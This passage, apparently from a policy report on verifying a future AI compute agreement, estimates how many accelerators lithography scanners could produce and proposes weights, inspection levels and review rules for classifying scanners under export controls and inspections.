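The simplest kind of multi-patterning splits a dense pattern between two or more masks. The scanner exposes the first pattern, the fab etches it, and the scanner exposes the next pattern in the gaps. Each exposure has to align with the one before to within a few nanometers, so overlay (how accurately a scanner aligns one pattern with another) matters as much as resolution.

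A second method, self-aligned patterning, needs fewer exposures but more work on other machines. The scanner prints widely spaced lines once. The fab coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line. Repeating this process gives four lines for every line the scanner printed. The fab still has to use the scanner again to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

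SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, which the chip research firm published in early 2023, has the arithmetic for this quadruple patterning. To get the 40 nm wiring of a 7 nm chip, the scanner only has to print lines that repeat every 160 nm, a half-pitch of 80 nm. The Rayleigh formula, turned round, then gives the difficulty of that exposure:

k₁ = half-pitch × NA / λ

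A lower k₁ means a harder exposure, and the lowest possible value is 0.25. The table uses SemiAnalysis' figures for wiring and apertures and adds two cases calculated with the same formula, immersion and KrF, both at 40 nm.

| Machine | Wiring repeats every | Half-pitch to print | k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, NA 1.35 | 40 nm (TSMC 7 nm) | 80 nm | 0.56 |
| Immersion, NA 1.35 | 28 nm (TSMC 5 nm) | 56 nm | 0.39 |
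| Dry 193 nm, NA 0.93 | 40 nm (TSMC 7 nm) | 80 nm | 0.39 |
| KrF, NA 0.93 | 64 nm (TSMC 16 and 12 nm) | 128 nm | 0.48 |
| KrF, NA 0.93 | 40 nm (TSMC 7 nm) | 80 nm | 0.30 |

By resolution alone, an immersion scanner can print the wiring of a 5 nm chip, and a good dry machine can print that of a 7 nm chip. SemiAnalysis considers the second achievable but less economical than using immersion. The resolution comparison is a calculation, not a demonstration, and it leaves out overlay. The first DUV machine, which Nikon released in 1988, had an overlay of 100 nm, against 1.5 nm for an immersion model that ASML released in 2022. In wiring with a 40 nm pitch, an error of 10 nm would be half the width of a line. Old machines are probably less of a threat in practice than their resolution suggests, but the table suggests that the best dry machines deserve a second look.

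Immersion scanners have already made advanced chips without EUV. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2022. Its latest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, by Epoch AI's figures, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest accelerators. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, reports that the chip is significantly less dense than 5 nm chips from TSMC and Samsung, although some reports call N+3 a 5 nm process. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* says that SMIC reached this level with equipment it bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

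Ball told Congress that immersion machines sold to China for older chips end up in stockpiles or on more advanced production lines.

Multi-patterning greatly lowers SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, because every added step is another chance of a defect. All the yield figures come from outsiders. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who looked at a Huawei phone processor and two AI accelerators and estimated yields of 25 to 46 percent on a 7 nm-class process and 15 to 36 percent on a 5 nm-class one. An analyst at the bank TD Cowen put the yield of SMIC's 5 nm pilot line below 20 percent. A Korean news report, reposted as SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, expected a yield of about 30 percent and a price 50 percent above TSMC's. The American Enterprise Institute gives similar figures, with yields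 as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent higher, but it took them from the trade press, so they may not be independent.

A commercial chipmaker would struggle to survive on such low yields, but a state that wanted a few thousand accelerators in secret could easily afford to discard four out of five dies.

### What Huawei has produced

Huawei designs the Ascend line of accelerators and increasingly depends on SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 figure is a poor measure of how many accelerators immersion scanners in China can make, because Huawei was still using up dies made abroad. It had bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

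The 2026 figure is better evidence because about 1.07 million of the 1.5 million are Ascend 950s, which Epoch AI expects to rely much more on SMIC. Each 950 has roughly half the arithmetic performance of an H100. The year's production comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Nobody outside SMIC seems to know how many advanced wafers it can make. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a projection of 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 by 2026 and 80,000 by 2027. Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips* (2026) collects other forecasts. One has SMIC at 60,000 by late 2025, while Nikkei Asia put all of China below 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may come from what each writer counts as advanced. TrendForce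 reports that Hua Hong, which used to concentrate on mature nodes, has also moved into advanced production.

Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei more than logic does. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American export controls took effect, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up its share in 2026. Domestic HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of the year's accelerators. Half of the total, 750,000 units, avoid the shortage by using a slower kind of memory. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

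This has an awkward consequence for verification. An inspectorate that tracked only HBM would miss half of Huawei's accelerators.

### From scanner hours to accelerators

The capacity of a scanner follows from a short formula:

wafers per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

Multiplying the number of wafers by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield gives the number of working dies. Dividing that by the number of dies in each accelerator gives the number of accelerators.

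Most of the inputs for immersion scanners come from the American Enterprise Institute. It puts the models that China mainly buys at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A machine running nonstop at the lower speed would make 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion scanner has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, who wrote the analysis, argue for tighter export controls, so they have a reason to emphasize what the machines can do. They also take the speed from a 2015 ASML press release and the step count from a 2016 trade article.

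At the higher number of repeats, a wafer needs 116 exposures, of which 68 are ordinary and 48 are critical. With two exposures per critical layer, it needs 92. If the 80 steps already include the repeats, it needs 80.

An illustrative uptime of 70 percent, which allows for maintenance and waiting, leaves 1.69 million exposures a year. At 116 exposures per wafer, that is about 14,500 wafers.

A SemiAnalysis estimate from three years earlier is close to the formula's result. It estimated that SMIC's DUV machines, of which there were over a hundred, could support well over 100,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a month, which works out at roughly 12,000 wafers per machine per year. The machine and wafer counts are both imprecise, so this is only a rough check.

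The next input is dies per wafer. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of them once the incomplete ones at the edge are gone. For yield, a standard approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D the density of defects. Epoch AI supposes that a phone chip of 137 mm² yields 70 percent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. A die of 400 mm² would then yield 35 percent and one of 800 mm² only 12 percent. The exponential explains why Huawei chose two smaller dies over one the size of the H100's. The 35 percent also falls in the middle of Wang's range for 7 nm, though it may be generous for N+3.

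A wafer therefore yields about 49 good dies. Matching one H100 takes two Ascend 950s, or four dies, so each wafer provides about 12 H100-equivalents.

An EUV scanner handles 220 wafers an hour, or about 1.35 million wafer exposures a year at 70 percent uptime. If it prints only the dozen critical layers, once each, it can process about 112,000 wafers a year. Each wafer holds sixty H100-sized dies, of which 36 work at an illustrative yield of 60 percent.

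To compare the two fairly, the table adds a case in which the immersion scanner also prints only the critical layers and legacy tools print the rest.

| | Immersion, all layers | Immersion, critical layers | EUV, critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 1.69 million | 1.69 million | 1.35 million |
| Exposures per wafer | 116 | 48 | 12 |
| Wafers per year | 14,500 | 35,100 | 112,000 |
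| H100-equivalents per wafer | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| H100-equivalents per year | 174,000 | 421,000 | 4 million |
| Scanner-years for 10,000 | 0.06 (3 weeks) | 0.024 (9 days) | 0.0025 (22 hours) |
| Scanner-years for 100,000 | 0.6 (7 months) | 0.24 (12 weeks) | 0.025 (9 days) |

With these inputs, one EUV scanner is equivalent to about ten immersion scanners. A factor of about three comes from needing fewer exposures, and another factor of about three comes from better chips and higher yields. The ratio would fall to about five if the chip had 24 EUV layers instead of 12, and the industry is moving toward more EUV layers.

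The results are sensitive to the inputs. An immersion scanner that ran nonstop at 330 wafers an hour, exposed each critical layer only twice, and reached Wang's best yield of 46 percent could print the logic for 10,000 H100-equivalents in about a week. With 50 percent uptime, all 116 exposures and a yield of 25 percent, it would need nearly six weeks. Both figures assume that the scanner prints every layer, and the inputs are too uncertain to support a narrower range.

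The formula also lets us check the American Enterprise Institute's conclusions. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 machines China bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7 nm wafers a year. The formula gives 1.3 million at 70 percent uptime if those scanners print every layer, and 3.2 million only if other machines print the simpler ones. Fedasiuk and Torres's main claim is much safer. They say China's fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. At 49 good dies per wafer, this takes about 33,000 wafers, or between two and three immersion scanners working all year, so the claim would hold even if their inputs were wrong by a factor of ten.

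### What else an accelerator needs

These figures are upper bounds on what a state could get from a scanner, because they assume everything else is available. Each layer also needs machines for coating, deposition, etching and measurement, and self-aligned patterning adds more deposition and etching for every critical layer. Each design also needs its own set of masks. An EUV scanner that prints only critical layers at full speed would need four or five DUV machines to print the other layers.

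Immersion scanners also need specialized maintenance about every six months, which only their manufacturer, ASML, can provide, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS expects that China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year without this maintenance.

Packaging and memory also limit how many accelerators can be made. Epoch AI assumes in part of its model that a fifth of accelerators fail during packaging, which would raise the scanner time in the table by a quarter. Memory is a tighter limit, but how tight depends on the significant quantity. China's own HBM can support about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. A secret program to make 100,000 H100-equivalents would need over 80 percent of that HBM, and Huawei would certainly notice.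 A program to make 10,000 would need about 8 percent, or possibly none if it used the slower memory.

So the bottleneck that holds back Chinese industry would do little to stop a small diversion. If the significant quantity were 100,000, inspectors could reasonably expect memory and packaging to slow a cheat down, and could put some of their effort into inspecting those. If it were 10,000, they would have to take the scanner figures seriously.

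Printing is only part of the time a state needs to produce a working accelerator. A wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips, according to ASML, and Epoch AI uses a lag of five months in its model. Adding scanners lets a fab process more wafers at once, but each wafer must still go through every layer in order. A state that began misusing a scanner today would therefore probably have its first accelerators in about five months, whether it wanted 100 or 10,000. This is the closest figure to a conversion time that the sources support, and it assumes the fab already has a working process and a finished design.

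### How many machines there are, and where

ASML's sales are the best public guide to the number of scanners. The unit figures, except the one for immersion machines, come from *Financial performance*, a part of ASML's annual report. The American Enterprise Institute took the immersion figure from ASML's annual report for 2024. The shares of revenue come from Roy (2026), *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits*.

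| Class | Sold in 2024 | Sold in 2025 | Share of 2025 system revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 | 48 | 48% |
| Immersion DUV | 129 | 279 with legacy tools | 42% |
| Legacy tools | 245 | See immersion | 7% |
| Total | 418 | 327 | 97% (the rest is measuring equipment) |

Legacy machines made up well over half of the machines ASML sold in 2024, but brought in only 7 percent of its system revenue in 2025. Inspectors who gave every machine equal attention would spend most of their time on the cheapest ones.

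The table covers only ASML, which has about 83 percent of the lithography market, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, have a significant share of the market for older nodes. Yearly sales understate the number of machines in service, because about 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years still work, and many have changed owners. There are probably thousands of legacy tools worldwide, and no public list shows where they are.

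No EUV scanner is known to be in China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary reportedly worried that the technology might have arrived there, but ASML denied shipping China any EUV system or any part designed specifically for one (Liu 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Smuggling in a scanner would be difficult because it weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and takes a long time to install and calibrate.

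CNAS reports that Chinese companies bought 70 percent of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute uses the same figure to estimate that they bought about 90 machines that year. The House committee, which got data from ASML, says only that the share was a majority. It also found that China bought most of ASML's dry machines in 2023 and 2024.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives the most specific estimate of China's whole fleet, 350 immersion scanners in operation. Its author, who writes under a pseudonym and claims 30 years in lithography, opposes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China. The American Enterprise Institute, which wants controls at least as strict as the bill's, puts the fleet at "several hundred". The estimate is probably about right, since the two sources disagree on policy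 but give compatible figures, though neither shows how it counted the scanners.

China's purchases have since slowed, and its share of ASML's sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* describes these figures as shares of machines, but Roy gives the 33 percent as a share of system sales. The percentages therefore cannot safely be converted into a number of scanners.

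Elsewhere the fleet is growing quickly. ASML had planned to raise its production capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Demand will probably still exceed supply in both years, and customers already want to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). An agreement signed in 2028 would start with many more machines to inspect than one signed now.

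By the all-layers calculation, the 350 scanners in China could print logic for about 61 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 2 percent of that. Most of the machines must be making something else, such as memory, phone processors and 28 nm chips, or sitting idle part of the time. Even SMIC's projected 45,000 advanced wafers a month would occupy fewer than 40 of the 350 scanners.

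Cheating would be hard for inspectors to detect because it would need so little of this capacity. In a fab with 20 immersion scanners, the logic for 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 0.3 percent of a year's exposures, which an operator could hide among ordinary test runs and rework. The logic for 100,000 would take about 3 percent.

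## By what rule could the machines be sorted, and when would it need revision?

The safest rule would sort scanners by what they can physically print, regardless of current use. This would subject many machines that only make ordinary 28 nm chips to closer inspection than necessary, so the inspectorate would also have to consider each site's other equipment. The inspectorate would need to revise the sorting regularly, because upgrades, new Chinese scanners and progress in AI can all make an existing machine more important.

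### Capability, declared node or the whole site

In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls to depend on a tool's measurable performance. They list aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion. An inspectorate would add throughput, since a scanner that handles twice as many wafers can make twice as many chips.

Wavelength and aperture are a better basis for a firm line between classes of machine than overlay and throughput, because they are much harder to change. They are set by the light source and lens, so changing them more or less means building another machine. Better software, sensors or wafer stages can improve the overlay and throughput of a scanner that is already installed.

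Sorting by declared node would be gentler, because a fab that declared production at 28 nm or older would get light inspection. Most such declarations would probably be true, but a fab can move to a finer node with the scanners it already has. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has tested an immersion tool designed for 28 nm chips and used it for 7 nm, and possibly 5 nm. They also point out that under a capability rule, regulators don't have to prove what a buyer knew or intended.

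A capability rule covers many machines that aren't making advanced chips. SMIC's projected output of advanced wafers would occupy fewer than 40 of the roughly 350 immersion scanners in China. If every immersion scanner got closer inspection, about nine in ten of those in China would get it despite making chips that raise no concern. The number of scanners covered will also grow, since ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026).

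This is a smaller problem for inspections than for exports. If an export rule wrongly covers a harmless machine, ASML loses a sale and a fab loses a scanner. If an inspection rule makes the same mistake, inspectors waste some days and the fab has an unnecessary visit, and the inspectorate can correct the rule the following year.

A rule based on the whole site would take into account all of a fab's equipment. Self-aligned patterning needs extra deposition and etching for each critical layer, so a fab with barely enough deposition and etching machines for its declared 28 nm production could not switch many wafers to 7 nm. Such a fab could reasonably get lighter inspection than its scanners alone would suggest. But inspectors would need a full inventory, which is commercially sensitive and goes out of date whenever a machine moves. An operator could also move half-finished wafers to another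 building that has the missing equipment.

The MATCH Act, the US bill to restrict chipmaking tools in China, combines rules based on equipment with rules based on facilities and companies. The version proposed in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill (Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) lists equipment mainly by technical parameters. It separately covers any facility in China that makes advanced chips, certain facilities of companies already under US restrictions, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. It exempts existing fabs that belong to companies based outside China and the other countries of concern. An inspectorate could not copy that exemption, because a state could take over a foreign company's fab and use its scanners.

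### Where export controls draw the line

Since 2023, export controls have sorted immersion scanners by two measures of capability. One is resolution, which regulators calculate with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.25. The other is "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. ASML's immersion models have names such as NXT:1980i, and higher numbers generally mean newer machines.

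| Rule | Resolution | Overlay | Models it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch license rule, September 1, 2023 | 45 nm or finer | 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later |
| US rule, November 17, 2023, for machines going to advanced fabs | 45 nm or finer | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| Dutch extension, September 7, 2024 | 45 nm or finer | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
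| MATCH Act, June 2026 version | 45 nm or finer | Apparently no limit | All immersion scanners |

The last row requires some interpretation. The June version covers equipment that meets an existing US category, but it omits one of that category's parameters, the overlay test. Read that way, it covers every immersion scanner, however old.

The Dutch rule of 2023 treated two similar machines differently because of a small difference in overlay. For the next year, ASML needed a Dutch license to ship an NXT:2000i to any customer outside the European Union, but not to ship an NXT:1980Di. Both machines handle 275 wafers an hour, and their lenses have the same aperture. The NXT:2000i has an overlay of about 1.4 nm and the NXT:1980Di about 1.6 nm. That 0.2 nm difference is one percent of the width of the finest lines on a 7 nm chip, which are about 20 nm wide.

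Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that most of the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese firms bought in 2024 belonged to the NXT:1980 series, on the less restricted side of that line. The Dutch extension came only in September of that year, and Fedasiuk and Torres count a two-year window in which Chinese firms could stockpile. An inspection scheme with a sharp overlay threshold would also encourage stockpiling on the less restricted side, and a state could upgrade the machines after installing them.

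The resolution limit is much sturdier. With 193 nm light and a k₁ of 0.25, a scanner needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm. A lens in air cannot exceed 1, and a good dry machine, at 0.93, reaches about 52 nm. The 45 nm limit therefore separates immersion scanners from all dry ones, and no owner can move a dry scanner across it by installing new software. An inspectorate could use it as the main dividing line below EUV, then use overlay and throughput to judge how much each immersion scanner matters.

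### A weight for each scanner

The IAEA's effective kilogram lets it compare different kinds of nuclear material on one scale. A scanner counterpart could compare machines by the number of accelerators whose critical layers each could print in a year:

H100-equivalents per year = exposures per year ÷ critical exposures per wafer × H100-equivalents per wafer

weight = H100-equivalents per year ÷ 4 million

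The 4 million is the output of one standard EUV scanner under the assumptions used earlier, so the scanner has a weight of 1. The unit and the weights are invented for illustration.

Suppose an older immersion scanner handles 175 wafers an hour and has an overlay of 2.5 nm, just outside the US and Dutch limits. It would struggle with 7 nm chips, but it could probably make 12 nm ones, whose finest wiring needs two exposures per layer. Nvidia's V100 accelerator, a 12 nm chip from 2017, has a die as large as the H100's and does about an eighth as much arithmetic. At an illustrative yield of 60 percent, a wafer has 36 good V100 dies, which together do as much arithmetic as about 4.5 H100s.

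| Machine | Exposures per year | Critical exposures per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer | H100-equivalents per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, standard model | 1.35 million | 12 | 36 | 4 million | 1 |
| Immersion, NXT:1980 series, making 7 nm chips | 1.69 million | 48 | 12 | 421,000 | 0.10 |
| Older immersion, making 12 nm chips | 1.07 million | 24 | 4.5 | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| i-line (365 nm) | n/a | Cannot print them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

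The older immersion scanner can supply more computing power than its node suggests. Its chips are far worse than 7 nm ones, but they need half as many exposures and more of them work. An NXT:1980 scanner that switched from 7 nm to 12 nm chips would lose only about a quarter of its output in H100-equivalents. The node is therefore a poor guide to a scanner's potential computing output, which is another argument against sorting by declared node.

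The i-line tool gets a zero only because the rule counts critical layers alone. Accelerators also need i-line exposures, for example for the interposer. If an i-line machine handled 200 wafers an hour, with ten exposures per interposer wafer and twenty interposers on each wafer, it could serve over two million accelerators a year. A weight based on how many accelerators a machine helps to make would therefore rank it above the immersion scanners. That would be a mistake, because a state could easily replace an i-line tool, and the weight should measure what a state would find hard to get elsewhere.

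An inspectorate could use these weights to compare whole fleets. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chips, and links to a report that 270 ASML scanners there can make 7 nm processors. If the other 73 count as older immersion scanners, the fleet's total weight is about 32, so on paper it could do the work of about 32 EUV scanners, or two thirds of the 48 that ASML sold in 2025.

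An agreement could also turn weights into inspection levels by estimating how long one machine would take to print a significant quantity. For example, a machine could get intensive inspection if it needs less than a month and intermediate inspection if it needs longer. A machine that cannot print the critical layers would be declaration-only.

| Machine | Time to print 100,000 | Level | Time to print 10,000 | Level |
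|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 9 days | Intensive | 22 hours | Intensive |
| Immersion, NXT:1980 series | 12 weeks | Intermediate | 9 days | Intensive |
| Older immersion | 6 months | Intermediate | 18 days | Intensive |
| i-line | Never | Declaration-only | Never | Declaration-only |

Each machine's level would determine what inspectors check on it. The total weight of the machines at a site could determine how many days inspectors may spend there, as the number of effective kilograms does in the IAEA's formulas. Twenty older immersion scanners have the same total weight as one EUV scanner, so a large fab could get many inspection days even if none of its machines was at the intensive level.

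### Where the comparison with enrichment fails

Enrichment is a property of the material that an inspector can measure, and uranium at 4 percent stays at 4 percent until somebody processes it. But a scanner's output depends on how its owner uses it and on the rest of the production line, so its weight can change even if the machine itself does not. An NXT:1980 scanner would have a weight of 0.28 if it needed only two exposures per critical layer and 46 percent of the dies worked, but 0.08 if it needed four exposures and 25 percent of the dies worked.

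Scan


ner weights also do not add up the way kilograms of plutonium do. A state can combine two 4 kg stores of plutonium into a significant quantity. Ten immersion scanners at ten research institutes have the same total weight as one EUV scanner, but they would produce nothing without etching and deposition machines. A site's total weight is therefore an upper bound on what it could make, and the inspectorate could lower that total where the site clearly lacks other equipment.

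Lastly, a state can misuse a scanner without moving it, whereas it has to take uranium out of the store to divert it. The weight describes a rate of production, so a machine with a low weight could still print a significant quantity if it went uninspected for long enough. An older immersion scanner could print the critical layers for 10,000 H100-equivalents in 18 days, or over a year using 5 percent of its time.

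### Upgrades and second-hand parts

A state can raise a scanner's weight by upgrading it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have spent the past two years improving their ASML machines with upgrades from secondary channels. The US Commerce Department tried to limit this in December 2024 by restricting software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres say its restrictions slow China meaningfully, but that China's domestic software industry can get around them.

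They think buying a scanner in pieces and assembling it at home would be much harder for a state than buying a complete machine, so they would control whole machines first and components later. The June version of the MATCH Act already covers components, including deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place.

Inspectors would need to record each machine's serial number and the parts that determine its performance, mainly the lens, light source, wafer stage and software version. If they recorded only the serial number, they would miss most upgrades, because it stays the same when the owner replaces parts. Under the weighting used here, upgrading an older scanner from 175 to 275 wafers an hour would raise its weight from 0.05 to almost 0.08. Better overlay might also let it make 7 nm chips.

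### Chinese-built scanners

China began mass-producing its own immersion scanners in 2026. Shanghai Aishengna leads the work, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters on July 28. The state-owned company was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as its first customers.

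These machines are still much worse than ASML's. Potkin's source expected them to need further testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that building a handful of machines is very different from building tools that run thousands of wafers reliably. In October Chiu wrote that they were not ready for production. In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion scanners to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. It put ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7 percent.

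The end of ASML's near-monopoly matters more for verification than the small numbers do. An inspectorate could list most of the recent immersion scanners by asking ASML for its sales records, but it could not get such records from Aishengna, which has no website and has published nothing about its operations.

Chinese EUV scanners would be a bigger change, since each could have as much weight as ten immersion scanners. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype, and in July Potkin described it as still years from production. Stratfor's *China* (2026), citing The Information, refers to several equipment makers developing prototypes. The weighting formula would give a prototype that prints no chips a weight of zero, which is clearly wrong for a machine that could become the most important in the country. An inspectorate would do better to put all EUV scanners, including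 prototypes, straight into the intensive level.

### The MATCH Act and the end of servicing

A scanner can also lose weight. The MATCH Act could cut off some of the ASML maintenance that keeps China's immersion scanners working.

The bill has become milder since its introduction. In April 2026 its sponsors proposed to ban sales and servicing of the most essential tools in China, except at fabs under US or allied control, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). Freifeld of Reuters then reported a narrower version that required licenses for servicing covered facilities and dropped the policy of refusing them. The June version defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, calibration, software updates, training and even passing on good maintenance practice.

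In July, members of Congress moved to put the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The measures had needed only his approval to join the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The MATCH Act is therefore likely to become law soon. Faisal reports that it would give allies 150 days to align their controls, whereas the June version allowed 240.

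ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch foreign ministry's main complaint is that the bill reaches beyond US borders. Chiu argues nearly the opposite of Dassen, that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's progress on its own machines. Both could be partly right, since working foreign scanners help Chinese engineers learn and losing access to them makes the state spend more. The timing doesn't settle the question, because China set up Aishengna long before the MATCH Act but within weeks of the first Dutch license rule. ASML also has a financial interest in opposing the limits, as it expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

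An inspectorate should be slow to lower the weight of a scanner that has lost its servicing. Its owner might keep it running with parts from other machines, stripping half the fleet to keep the other half working well. The inspectorate would also lose information when servicing ended, because the engineers who visit a scanner twice a year know its condition and configuration better than anyone else outside the fab. If the final law requires permission for servicing, as Faisal reports, the licensing authorities could make sharing service records a condition of each license.

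### Falling compute thresholds

A machine can also become more important without changing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fab controls to become less effective as the computing power needed to violate the agreement falls, because a fab small and simple enough to build in secret could then make the necessary chips.

They identify two causes of the fall. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability, so negotiators have to lower the limit to keep covering it. Better hardware and methods of training across slow connections let the same amount of computing fit into smaller or more scattered facilities.

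Existing proposals differ widely on where the limit should be. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The MIRI draft would monitor clusters above 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses above 10¹⁷ operations a second and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the limits are about 100 and 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path*, and 1,000 and 100,000 in *Keep the Future Human*.

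Under the illustrative one-month limit for intensive inspection, an EUV scanner reaches the intensive level at any significant quantity below about 340,000 H100-equivalents. A scanner of the NXT:1980 series reaches it when the significant quantity falls to 35,000, and the older immersion scanner at about 17,000. If negotiators began with a significant quantity of 100,000 and later reduced it to 10,000, every immersion scanner would move up a level, to intensive inspection.

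Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centers would defeat the agreement sooner than secret fabs would, because even a small secret fab would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. They also point out that inspectors who track every new chip only have to search for hidden computing power once, when the agreement starts. If small data centers are impossible to find, it becomes more important to stop chips from reaching them, including chips made with older scanners.

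Older chips need more power for the same computation. Eight V100s draw about 2.4 kilowatts, while the H100 they replace draws 0.7. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 H100s but only for enough V100s to match about 3,000 H100s. A state that made its chips on older scanners would therefore find it harder to hide a large cluster, although it could still easily conceal the equivalent of a few hundred H100s.

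Dry scanners would be next if the limit kept falling. At 28 nm, an immersion scanner needs only one exposure for each critical layer, and a dry 193 nm machine could in principle print the same wiring with multi-patterning. Google's first TPU, an AI chip from 2015, used a 28 nm process. It could run trained models but not train new ones, so a chip like it would matter only under an agreement that also limited how states use AI.

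### A rule for reviewing the classes

All these changes could happen within a few years, so negotiators should decide in advance how to respond. The June version of the MATCH Act offers a model. It would require an annual review of which machines to control, and the whole section would expire after five years. Under the Act's main test, a machine counts as a "chokepoint" if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume.

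That test makes sense for trade restrictions, which achieve little once China can make the machines itself. It would be wrong for inspections, because an inspectorate that used it would stop watching immersion scanners just as China began to make them in large numbers. Automatic expiry would also be dangerous, because machines would go uninspected if states failed to agree on an extension.

A review rule for inspections could have three parts, all of them illustrative:

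- The inspectorate recalculates every weight once a year, using measured throughput, overlay and yields. If states cannot agree on a change, the old classes stay in force.
- Some events lead to an immediate review: a major upgrade, a new manufacturer's first delivery to a fab, the end of vendor servicing, a lower significant quantity, or the discovery of a chip that a fab's declared process could not have made.
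- After such an event, a machine can move up a level at once. It can move down only at the annual review.

Moving machines quickly to stricter inspection and slowly to lighter inspection would annoy their owners, but a few months of unnecessary inspections would do less harm than missing a secret production line. The IAEA set a modest precedent when it began monitoring neptunium and americium, which its statute does not define as nuclear material.

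Aishengna's scanners are a good test of the rule. The first delivery to SMIC would trigger an immediate review. Nobody outside the project knows the machine's throughput or overlay, but it uses 193 nm light and immersion, so the inspectorate could give it the older immersion scanner's weight of 0.05 until it had measurements. With a significant quantity of 10,000, that weight would mean intensive inspection. If Aishengna met its targets, there would be 25 machines by the end of 2027. Their total weight of 1.25 would add only about 4 percent to that of China's existing fleet, so the extra work would be small.

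Suppose inspectors then found that the machines had half the assumed throughput and half the assumed yield. The weight would fall to about 0.0125, and each scanner would need over ten weeks to print the logic for 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the next annual review, the inspectorate would move the machines down to the intermediate level. A rule that applied only after machines reached high volume and comparable performance might not have covered them until the mid-2030s.

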